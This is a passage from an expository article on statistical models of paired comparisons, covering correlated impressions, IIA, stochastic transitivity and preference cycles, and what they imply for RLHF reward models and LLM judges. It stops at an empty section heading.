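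Complex items are unlikely to meet even the weaker requirement. Two essays can share their facts, structure and tone and differ in one paragraph, while a third essay on the same subject has nothing else in common with either. A reader's opinion of the shared parts may change from day to day, but it affects the impressions of the first two essays equally and cancels when the reader compares them. Only the parts that differ make the comparison vary. If the shared parts account for 80% of the variance of each impression, the correlation r between the two impressions is 0.8.

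The table shows the effect for two items with dispersions of 1 and a true gap of 0.5.

| r | Standard deviation of the difference | Choices for the better item | Gap according to Case V |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 61% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 64% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 79% | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 94% | 2.24 |

The better item wins 64% of choices when r is 0 and 79% when r is 0.8. Two responses that share most of their features are therefore easier to tell apart than two unlike responses with the same gap in quality. Case V converts the higher percentage into a larger gap, overstating the true gap by a factor of 1/√(1 − r).

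### Rectangles, lotteries and phone plans

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo had prison inmates in Michigan pick the larger rectangle in each of a series of pairs. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reproduces three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and when the inmates compared them, they picked each half the time. The third was slightly larger than both and close in shape to one of them. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape and 67% of the time against the other, although the difference in area was the same.

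If all the dispersions are equal and r is 0 for the unlike pair, these percentages imply an r of about 0.82 for the like pair. Case V can't represent this difference in r. Fitted to the three percentages by averaging, it places the rectangle that resembles the largest one below the other and predicts that it would win 42% of their direct comparisons. But the two have equal areas, and the inmates split evenly between them. A Case V fit therefore underrates an item that resembles something slightly better.

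The same result contradicts a more general property, simple scalability, which Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, attribute to David Krantz (1964) and Tversky (1972). Under simple scalability, each item has a strength that doesn't depend on the other options, and the strengths alone determine how often people choose it. Two rectangles that tie with each other must then have equal strengths, so whatever curve the model uses, they should do equally well against the third.

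Similar results exist for preferences, where there is no right answer. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, who adjusted a low-risk and a high-risk lottery for each of 21 students until the student was equally likely to choose either. The students then chose a slightly better version of the low-risk lottery over the original 95% of the time, but over the high-risk lottery only 78% of the time. In an older thought experiment, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, even after a bell is added to the bicycle, but would immediately choose the bicycle with the bell over the one without it.

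In the last two examples, one option is at least as good as its near-twin in every respect, so the chooser has nothing to trade off. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, studied the range from such easy cases to hard ones. They asked people to choose the cheaper of two phone plans for a customer with known data use, so every problem had a correct answer. For each of 662 problems, they divided the difference in total cost by the sum of the differences on the separate fees. This ratio is 1 if one plan is at least as cheap on every fee, and it approaches 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel. When people saw a problem again, they changed their answer about 5% of the time at the high end of the ratio and more than four times as often at the low end. The pattern held after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in total cost.

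*Is Complexity the Problem?* (May 2026) considers a rival explanation, that violations of simple scalability come from differences between people rather than from hard comparisons. Pooled percentages can't separate the two explanations, because people who like one item also tend to like a very similar one, which produces a correlation across the group even if nobody changes their mind. This objection applies less to the phone-plan result, because Shubatt and Yang measured changes of mind within the same person and assigned the problems at random.

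Two items are easier to compare when they are more alike, provided the difference in their value stays the same. Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on "Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs"*, points out that making two items more alike can also bring them closer in value, so the net effect can go either way. In the frog data, females chose call B over call A 63% of the time, A over C 84% and B over C 69%. B is the best call and C the worst, yet the frogs discriminated better between A and C than between B and C, which Natenzon attributes to A and C being more alike. But A and B were also more alike than B and C, and the frogs made the most errors on that pair, which Natenzon explains by A and B being close in value. Without a separate measure of the difference in value, similarity can explain either a high or a low error rate.

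He and Natenzon study a class of models that allows for both influences. The share of choices for i over j depends on

(u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)

where u is the value of an item and d is a distance that grows as the two items become less alike. Thurstone's law with correlations belongs to this class, and its d is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions.

### A third option

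Correlation has another consequence when people choose from more than two items. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the probability of choosing item i from any set is

P(i) = e^si / (sum of e^sj over all items j in the set)

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing P(i) by P(j) cancels the sum and leaves e^(si − sj), so the odds between two items don't depend on which other items are offered. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

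The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit him with identifying the model's main shortcoming. Suppose a listener chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. The listener also chooses Debussy 60% of the time over a second recording of the same symphony, under another conductor, and chooses each Beethoven recording equally often when offered only those two. Luce's formula gives the three recordings strengths in the ratio 3:2:2, so it predicts that the listener will choose Debussy only 3/7 of the time, or 43%, when all three are available. It is implausible that a second version of the symphony would make a listener who usually prefers Debussy choose Beethoven more often than not.

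The better-known version uses buses. In the form given in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025), half of the population prefers red buses to blue ones, and half prefers company A's red buses to company B's. Luce's formula gives each of the three buses a third of the choices, so two thirds of the people would choose a red bus, although only half prefer red.

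A Thurstone model with correlations avoids this. Suppose the three buses have equal scale values and dispersions, and impressions of the two red buses have a correlation r with each other and none with impressions of the blue one. The model predicts that people offered all three buses choose the blue one 33% of the time if r is 0, 43% if r is 0.8, and 50% if r is 1. For every r, it predicts a 50–50 split between any two of the buses offered alone.

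So in this case comparisons in pairs carry no information about r at all. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a general version: for any three or more items in a Thurstone model with unrestricted correlations, infinitely many combinations of averages, dispersions and correlations give exactly the same percentages for every pair. Choices of the best of three do determine them, up to the arbitrary zero point and unit and anything that raises or lowers all items together. A survey from January 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), reports a related limit on learning what types of judges a group contains, which likewise requires rankings of three or more responses. (The covariance estimates for Chatbot Arena came from pairs only because Ameli and colleagues restricted the correlations to three hidden factors.)

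Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried their method on ratings of films and jokes and on rankings of sushi. The estimated correlations between films ranged from about −0.46 to 0.66, with the highest between two parts of *The Lord of the Rings*. They then used each person's ranking of four items to predict that person's preference between two others. The model fitted to best-of-three choices did about as well as the logistic model on jokes and films, and two percentage points better (68% against 66%) on one of the sushi datasets. Strong correlations may not improve predictions much if differences in average popularity already explain most choices.

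### The argument of "RLHF and IIA"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human choices, usually through a reward model. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argued that human preferences for text must violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any text has near-equivalents. If people choose between "dog" and "cat" as a guess at someone's favourite pet, adding "feline" shouldn't make "dog" less popular, but IIA implies that it would.

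Xu and colleagues ran their experiment on one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They trained one reward model on 800 queries with one answer of each kind, and another on 800 queries with one short answer and three informative ones. A version of GPT-4 chose among the answers, with instructions to look for an informative one 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It picked an informative answer about 70% of the time, whether the query had two answers or four.

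The reward model trained on pairs correctly scored the informative answers higher. The one trained on sets of four tended to score the short answers higher, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%. As with the buses, the three informative answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single short answer gets 30%, and IIA implies that the answer with the larger share is better.

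Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the flaw isn't pronounced in the most common approach, fitting a reward model to pairs. They also analysed inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, two less common training methods that can fail on pairs. Both use the probability of producing an exact wording as a measure of how good it is. In their simplified analysis of inclusive learning, if 60% of people prefer an idea with ten possible wordings and 40% prefer one with a hundred, the trained model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Long answers have more possible wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expected these methods to favour length.

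They left the remedy open but suggested converting each choice from four answers into several pairs. The obvious way, counting the chosen answer as beating each of the other three, doesn't work in their own example. In 100 queries, an informative answer would beat the short one 70 times and the short one would beat an informative answer 90 times, so the short answer would still come out ahead. A full ranking of the four would solve the problem here. The 70 rankings that favour informative answers would each give three wins over the short one, and the other 30 would each give three losses, which restores the 70–30 split.

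In later work, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues dropped IIA from the model of choice, which required collecting choices among three options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) instead changes the rule for combining judgments. It uses a maximal lottery, a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a majority comparison. In a simulation with invented preferences, RLHF almost always produced the majority's favourite of two responses, then switched to the other one after a third entered the data. The maximal lottery kept the original favourite. IIA here concerns whether adding an option to the data changes the trained model's output. RLHF can fail that test even though its formula for individual choices satisfies Luce's version of IIA.

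### Two samples from one model

Developers often collect judgments of two responses sampled from the same AI model. Such responses tend to share facts, structure and tone, so r should be high. Leaderboards usually compare answers from different models with different styles, so r should be lower. The same percentage would then stand for a smaller gap between two responses from one model than between two answers on a leaderboard.

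The difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a light edit of response A is 0.5 better than A, and response B, written in another style, is 1.0 better than A. All dispersions are 1, and r is 0.8 between A and the edit and 0 between A and B. People prefer the edit to A 79% of the time and B to A 76% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these two comparisons scores the edit above B, although people would prefer B to the edit 64% of the time in a direct comparison (again with r = 0).

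A fixed baseline creates the same problem on a larger scale. If the baseline answers come from an earlier version of one of the competing models, small improvements in that model will show up clearly, while equal improvements in another model won't. The resemblance also exaggerates the newer version's losses if it is slightly worse than the baseline.

Nobody seems to have measured how similarity affects people's judgments of AI text when the gap in quality is known, so all of this is still an argument. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 make the choices, *Jackpot!* used invented preferences, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used people but no AI text. The human votes on Chatbot Arena come closest, but the covariances estimated from them describe whole models rather than pairs of responses.

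Language models' own choices violate these assumptions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the condition on pairs that corresponds to simple scalability, in every combination of model and dataset it tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios, and their choices satisfied IIA least well of six axioms. These results are a reason for caution with LLM judges, but people may behave differently.

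The rectangle experiment would be easy to repeat with text. An experimenter could take an answer, write a second version in a different style, and check that people split about evenly between the two. The experimenter would then plant one factual error in a copy of the first version and have people compare the copy with each original. The gap in quality is the same in both comparisons, so any difference in the percentage who prefer the original comes from similarity. If the true figures were 79% and 64%, they would differ by more than three standard errors with 200 judgments of each pair.

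### Choosing and recording pairs

The easiest way to get consistent judgments is to show people responses that differ in one respect. Shubatt and Yang's ratio illustrates the benefit. Suppose two options score (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5) on three equally important attributes. The first is better by 3 points in total, but the separate differences add up to 19, so the ratio is 0.16. If the first option scored (3, 14, 9) instead, it would still be better by 3 points, but the differences would add up to only 5, so the ratio would be 0.6. For AI responses, this could mean pairing a response with a copy that corrects one error or shortens one passage. People can reliably judge from such pairs whether a change is an improvement. Measuring how much accuracy they would give up for a clearer style requires comparisons between responses that differ in both.

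Evaluators should also record how similar the two responses in each pair are. The simplest measure is whether they came from the same model. A finer measure would be the proportion of text they share, or a separate similarity rating by other people. Similar responses are often close in quality too, so lower agreement on similar pairs wouldn't show that similarity makes judging harder.

Percentages from like and unlike pairs shouldn't go on one scale without a term for the correlation. Nested logit, a model from economics that He and Natenzon place in their class, offers a simple one. It sorts items into groups and divides the difference in scores by a number λ, between 0 and 1, whenever both items come from the same group:

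P = 1/(1 + e^−(si − sj)/λ)

For items from different groups, λ is 1. Treating the two rectangles of similar shape as a group gives a λ of about 0.41, and the formula reproduces all three percentages with equal scores for the two rectangles of equal area. An evaluator who treats each AI model as a group and uses a single λ for all groups adds only one parameter to the Bradley-Terry fit.

Estimating λ requires some responses to appear in both kinds of pairs. If people compare each model's responses only with other responses from the same model, a small λ with small gaps fits exactly as well as a large λ with large gaps. In that case it is safer to report the two kinds of comparison separately.

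Choices among three or more responses could also show which items belong together. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) defines two items as similar if adding any other option reduces their shares in the same proportion. Researchers can then infer similarity from people's choices without deciding which features of a text matter, but this takes many more judgments than recording where each response came from.

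## Cyclic preferences

A scale with one number per item puts the items in order. If people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their choices, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Allowing for unequal dispersions and correlated impressions doesn't change this, so a real cycle would refute every version of Thurstone's model in the last two sections. Real cycles are hard to establish, though, because people who choose inconsistently produce some cycles by chance.

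### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 65% of the time. How often should they prefer A to C? Psychologists distinguish three conditions, which apply whenever the two given percentages are at least 50%:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%, so that the majority choices agree with a single order.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 65%, the smaller of the two percentages.
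- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the larger of the two.

Case V is stricter than any of these because it adds the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C and predicts 82%. An evaluator who keeps a single scale but assumes no particular curve is left with the strong form. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* explains, the gap between A and C must then be at least as large as either of the other two.

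The table applies the conditions to examples from earlier sections, plus an invented cycle.

| Items X, Y and Z | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three invented responses | 70% | 65% | 80% | holds | holds | holds |
| Rectangles (largest, similar shape, different shape) | 85% | 50% | 67% | fails | holds | holds |
| Frog calls B, A and C | 63% | 84% | 69% | fails | holds | holds |
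| The invented responses that didn't fit Case V | 70% | 65% | 60% | fails | fails | holds |
| A cycle | 70% | 65% | 40% | fails | fails | fails |

When strong transitivity fails, preference percentages can be harder to estimate even if the order of the items is clear. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) examines how accurately one can estimate the percentages for all pairs of n items from a single judgment of each pair. If strong transitivity holds, the average squared error can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, almost as fast as under Bradley-Terry. If only the moderate or weak form holds, no method can guarantee much better accuracy than is possible with no assumptions at all. So an evaluator who knows the order of the items may still know very little about the size of any one preference.

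Shah and colleagues also cite several older experiments in which the strong form held even though particular curves, including the normal and logistic ones, did not fit the data. Experimenters deliberately designed the rectangles and lotteries described in the last section to be exceptions.

### What a cycle rules out

Thurstone models with normally distributed impressions can break the strong form but never the moderate one. The proof is short. Write d(A, B) for the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions of A and B. The difference between the impressions of A and C is the A–B difference plus the B–C difference, and the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations. Therefore

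d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Distances on a map obey the same rule, since the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B.

Now write z(A, B) for the normal deviate of the share of choices for A over B. Thurstone's law says that the gap between the scale values of A and B is z(A, B) × d(A, B). Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, and let m be the smaller of the two normal deviates. Adding the two gaps gives

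S_A − S_C = z(A, B) d(A, B) + z(B, C) d(B, C) ≥ m [d(A, B) + d(B, C)] ≥ m d(A, C)

Dividing by d(A, C) shows that z(A, C) is at least m. People must therefore prefer A to C at least as often as the smaller of the two given percentages, whatever the dispersions and correlations. (Weak transitivity is easier still to prove, because under the law a majority always favours the item with the higher scale value.)

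Models in He and Natenzon's wider class, which divide a difference in value by a distance, also satisfy moderate transitivity. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reports that He and Natenzon proved the converse as well, that any set of percentages satisfying moderate transitivity fits some model in the class.

A Thurstone model can violate the strong form. Suppose response A, from the section on dispersions, has a scale value of 0.5 and a dispersion of 0.5, a plain response B has a scale value of 0 and a dispersion of 0.5, and the ambiguous response C has a scale value of 0 and a dispersion of 3. People prefer A to B 76% of the time and split evenly between B and C, so the strong form requires them to prefer A to C at least 76% of the time, but they do so only 57% of the time. A failure of the strong form is a sign that some items are more ambiguous or more alike than others, which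 a richer Thurstone model can accommodate.

This proof depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that the impression of A is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, that of B 1, 6 or 8, and that of C 3, 5 or 7, all independently. Each response's impression averages 5, but A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. A cycle therefore rules out the normal models, but people could still be comparing momentary impressions, as Thurstone supposed.

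### Circular triads and chance

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a way to measure inconsistency in 1940, for a judge who compares every pair once. They counted circular triads, which are sets of three items where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use their formula to study LLM judges. If item i wins s_i comparisons, the number of circular triads among n items is

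T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triads. The second is the number of triads that are not circular, because each of these has exactly one item that beats the other two.

In this example, a 1 means that the judge preferred the row item to the column item.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
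| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The wins account for 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 of the ten triads, so the other three are circular. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the largest possible count, which is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. For five items the largest count is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

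A single reversed choice, E over A, causes all three circular triads. If the judge had instead reversed the neighbours A and B, the count would be zero and the coefficient 1. With 102 items, reversing the choice between the best and the worst creates 100 circular triads. Because the count depends heavily on which choice is reversed, it is a poor measure of how far a judge's choices are from a consistent order.

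The natural benchmark for the coefficient is a judge who answers at random. The three choices in a triad can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a random judge makes a quarter of all triads circular on average. With ten items, that is 30 of 120 triads, and since the maximum is 40, the coefficient averages 0.25. With five items it averages 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 in the example. About 12% of random judges would produce no circular triads among five items, so a perfect coefficient on so few items is weak evidence of consistency.

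Judges who aren't guessing also produce cycles by chance. For the three invented responses with shares of 70%, 65% and 80%, a person who judges each pair once produces a cycle 17.5% of the time, even though Case V describes the choices almost perfectly. If the responses were further apart, with 90% shares for each neighbouring pair under Bradley-Terry, the rate would be only 2%. Counting cycles in single judgments therefore mostly measures how close the items are. Repeated judgments of each pair are needed to show a real cycle, in which A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A more than half the time.

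### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such evidence. He listed seven earlier preference experiments, none with a significant violation of weak transitivity. He began with a sensible-looking rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence test scores are imprecise. The employer picks the higher-scoring of two candidates if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one.

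Someone could judge AI responses by a similar rule, rejecting a response if it has at least two more factual errors than the other and otherwise picking the better written one. Suppose A has two errors and excellent prose, B has one error and ordinary prose, and C has no errors and clumsy prose. Applying the rule without any randomness, this reader prefers A to B and B to C for the writing, but C to A for the accuracy.

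Tversky's experiment used five gambles, a to e. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. He expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance when comparing a and e.

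He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight judged all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Six of the eight students violated weak transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak transitivity for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. Asked whether the rule could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

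Because of the screening, we can't use the results to estimate how common cycles are, and Tversky did not claim otherwise. He wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible and under what conditions. The spacing of the gambles affected how many students passed the screening criterion. Of 36 other students, 13 passed it on the original set, six when he moved the chances of winning further apart, and eight when he moved the prizes closer together.

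### Consistent orders that add up to a cycle

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that a violation of weak transitivity doesn't show that anyone's preferences were ever cyclic. In its example, a professor can meet a student at the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C), and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings on three days. Listed nearest first, the places are A, B, C from one building, B, C, A from another, and C, A, B from the third. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although she follows a consistent order every day.

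Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a different test. If a person always chooses by some consistent order, which may change from one occasion to the next, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must hold both preferences at least 80% of the time, and so must choose A over C at least that often. Choosing A over C 70% of the time would satisfy weak transitivity but break this rule. The professor's choices follow the rule but violate weak transitivity.

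Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations about as often as a test at the 5% level would produce by chance. The choices of Tversky's most striking student show why his data could fit a mixture of consistent orders. The student chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%, so any such mixture implies a over e at least 30% of the time, or 6 choices in 20. The student chose a over e 3 times. A shortfall of three choices is weak evidence either way, and failing to reject transitivity in samples this small doesn't establish it. The other student's account of the rule still supports Tversky.

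*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) traces the controversy to Tversky's analysis, which didn't allow each participant to have a different true order. *Risky decision making* objects that claims of intransitivity did not properly allow for mixtures of true preferences, with or without response errors.

More recent evidence favours real cycles in at least one special setting. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on the paradox behind the impressions of 2, 4 and 9 above, in which each option is more likely than not to beat the next, and the last to beat the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations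 that combine transitive preferences with randomness.

The professor's arithmetic matters more for AI evaluation than the gambles, because it works equally well with people in place of days. Suppose a third of the judges care most about accuracy, a third about brevity and a third about warmth, and their rankings are as follows.

| Judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | A | B | C |
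| A third | B | C | A |
| A third | C | A | B |

Suppose every judge has a definite order of preference among three responses, but two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the responses contain no such cycle. Case V and Bradley-Terry give all three responses the same score and predict a 50–50 split for every pair. Anyone who looks only at the scores will wrongly conclude that the judges were indifferent.

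A circular triad in preference data can come from chance, from one person weighing several qualities, or from pooling people who are each consistent. Collecting more judgments of each pair removes the first cause but not the other two. If the judgments come from a mixed group, the pooled percentages can't distinguish between those two.

### Cycles in the choices of LLM judges

Most of the evidence on cycles in judgments of AI outputs comes from LLM judges. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four language models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triads were circular, far below the 25% expected from coin tosses. Yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triad, and for one model the share rose to two thirds when it judged fluency.

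These numbers are more compatible than they look. Eight summaries form 56 triads, so the overall rates correspond to an average of 0.4 to 2.3 circular triads per document. These averages obscure how concentrated the cycles are in particular documents. The worst document for one judge, Mistral Small 3.1, had 17 circular triads, so the judge's choices there were no more consistent than random answers, which average 14. Gupta and Kumar also repaired the rankings by reversing the fewest choices needed to remove all cycles, but this didn't improve their overall agreement with human ratings.

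Many of these cycles seem to arise by chance when the outputs are nearly equal in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the AI models it compared were closer in quality, as would be expected from chance. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo in every condition, at a fairly constant rate. The study attributes this to a failure to tell the outputs apart, so that biases determined the choices. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that rewording the instructions, in an earlier trial of six prompt templates, brought only limited improvement. It proposes filtering inconsistent judgments out of the data used to train LLM judges.

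*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, with 50 items in each set. The violations of strong transitivity were larger than a single scale with independent, identically distributed noise would produce. They also persisted when the wording and presentation order stayed fixed.

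The study then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry scales, in which each choice follows one of several consistent orders. On pairs held back from the fit, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single scale in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. In the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, for example, Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, ranked third in two orders and 41st in the dominant one. The two orders that ranked it third together accounted for 41% of the comparisons.

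The study wrongly treats strong transitivity as a property of all Thurstone models. Only models with independent noise of equal spread must obey it, so the study's test doesn't rule out unequal spreads or correlated impressions. The study acknowledges that it can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture. Some of the reported patterns are nevertheless cycles, which no Gaussian model allows if the percentages are accurate. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

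Pokharel and colleagues used three small language models to rank households for housing aid and patients for emergency treatment. They report that the share of circular triads stays constant as the number of cases grows, whereas it falls in their Bradley-Terry simulation. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, so a random triad from a smaller set is also a random triad from the whole, and the expected share would stay constant under any model. Their more useful finding is that the models that were most consistent within a run were not the most repeatable across runs. Llama produced the fewest circular triads on every dataset but never the most repeatable ranking. Qwen produced the most repeatable ranking on every dataset and usually the most circular triads.

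Language models don't readily reproduce Tversky's result. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave his gambles and similar ones to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and collected 60,000 choices. Substantial evidence that a model violated transitivity was rare, and it appeared only in the versions trained to chat or follow instructions. They limited the models to a one-token answer, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before choosing.

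The judges in these studies are mostly models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may produce fewer cycles, but a lower rate could mean either that they distinguish similar responses more reliably or that they apply the same bias every time.

### What is known about people

No study seems to have reported how often people's comparisons of AI responses form cycles. Many preference datasets can't be used to measure this. If people see only two responses to a prompt, the data for that prompt contain no triads. Ratings don't help either, because averages on a numerical scale can't form a cycle. The human judgments of summaries that Gupta and Kumar used have this limitation.

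Votes on Chatbot Arena do contain triads, but each item there is a whole AI model, and different people vote on answers to different questions. A cycle in those votes could come from pooling questions as well as people. If A usually beats B on coding, B beats C on poems and C beats A on medical questions, the combined votes can form a cycle even though every answer has a fixed quality. The misfit that Makur and Singh found for long lists of models doesn't establish that the votes contain cycles, because their test is sensitive to any departure from a single scale.

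The closest human evidence comes from moral dilemmas. *Multiple latent orderings* also fitted its mixture to existing human answers about whom a runaway car should spare. One order protected children and pregnant women (59% of the weight), another protected doctors and executives (26%), and a third had the remaining 15%. Because the answers came from a crowd, the orders may reflect different groups of people, individuals changing their minds, or both. They suggest that pooling answers is a concern where values differ, but people may disagree much less about which of two explanations of photosynthesis is clearer.

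Judging from the psychological evidence, large cycles within one person's preferences are probably rare unless the responses trade off several qualities in small steps. Cycles in human data more likely come from pooling different people's judgments, which can produce them even when nobody behaves unusually. This conclusion is inferred from studies of gambles and the arithmetic of pooling, and a modest experiment could test it.

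### Finding out whether cycles are real

Cycles can be detected only if people compare all three pairs in a triad. If people compare each response only with a shared baseline, no triad is complete and no analysis can detect a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove a general version of this for their tests. Random selection of pairs leaves few complete triads. If each pair has a 40% chance of selection, only 6.4% of triads are complete, and at 10%, 0.1% are.

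The practical remedy is to collect complete sets of comparisons for some prompts, which needn't take much of the budget. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs and ten triads. If the same person judges all ten pairs, the evaluator can compare triads from a single judge with triads assembled from three different judges. In the example of the three equal groups, no single judge produces a circular triad, but a third of the triads assembled from randomly chosen judges are circular. A clear difference would suggest that pooling the judges produced the cycles.

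An evaluator can test whether a circular triad arose by chance or from a rule like the one Tversky's students followed by showing it to the same judge again later. For the invented responses with shares of 70%, 65% and 80%, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would occur by chance only 9% of the time. A judge who follows a rule would repeat it almost every time.

Singh and Davidov developed more powerful tests than the count of circular triads. Their tests fit a single scale and sum the squared differences between the observed and fitted results, much as Mosteller's did. They are mainly for graded comparisons, such as winning margins in basketball or judgments of how much better one response is, but can be extended to plain choices. The tests assume that results depend on differences between scores, so a rejection indicates that the scale fits poorly, but the majority choices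 may still agree with a single order.

All these tests assume that a scale or an order exists and look for evidence against it. When they find none, the sample may have been too small. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead made the failure of weak transitivity the null hypothesis. Each triad could be circular in two directions. The test measures how strongly the data contradict each direction and takes the smallest value over all triads. If this value exceeds 4.23, the evaluator can conclude at the 5% level that weak transitivity holds. The threshold is the same for any number of items.

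For shares of 70%, 65% and 80%, the statistic is about 0.256 times the number of judgments per pair, so 17 judgments per pair are enough if the observed shares match these exactly. If the better response wins only 55% of the time in each pair, about 420 judgments per pair are needed. The task gets harder with more items, because the result depends on the least convincing triad. The test also needs the same number of independent judgments for every pair. It is realistic for a handful of AI models on a leaderboard, but for individual responses it is realistic only if they differ clearly in quality.

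A Bayesian model can report how strong the evidence is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split the log-odds for each pair into a difference between scores and a cyclic remainder. In an invented example with three items, people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 65% and A to C 60%. The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.85, 0.62 and −0.41. These would sum to zero if the items fit on a single scale, but they sum to 1.06, so the cyclic remainder for each pair is a third of that, or 0.35. Subtracting it leaves score differences of 0.49 between A and B and 0.27 between B and C.

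The model shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it, and it gives the probability that each form of transitivity holds. It can also attribute some of the cyclic part to known features of the pairs, which for AI responses could include differences in length or accuracy. Okahara and colleagues applied the model to dominance contests between animals.

### Judging qualities separately

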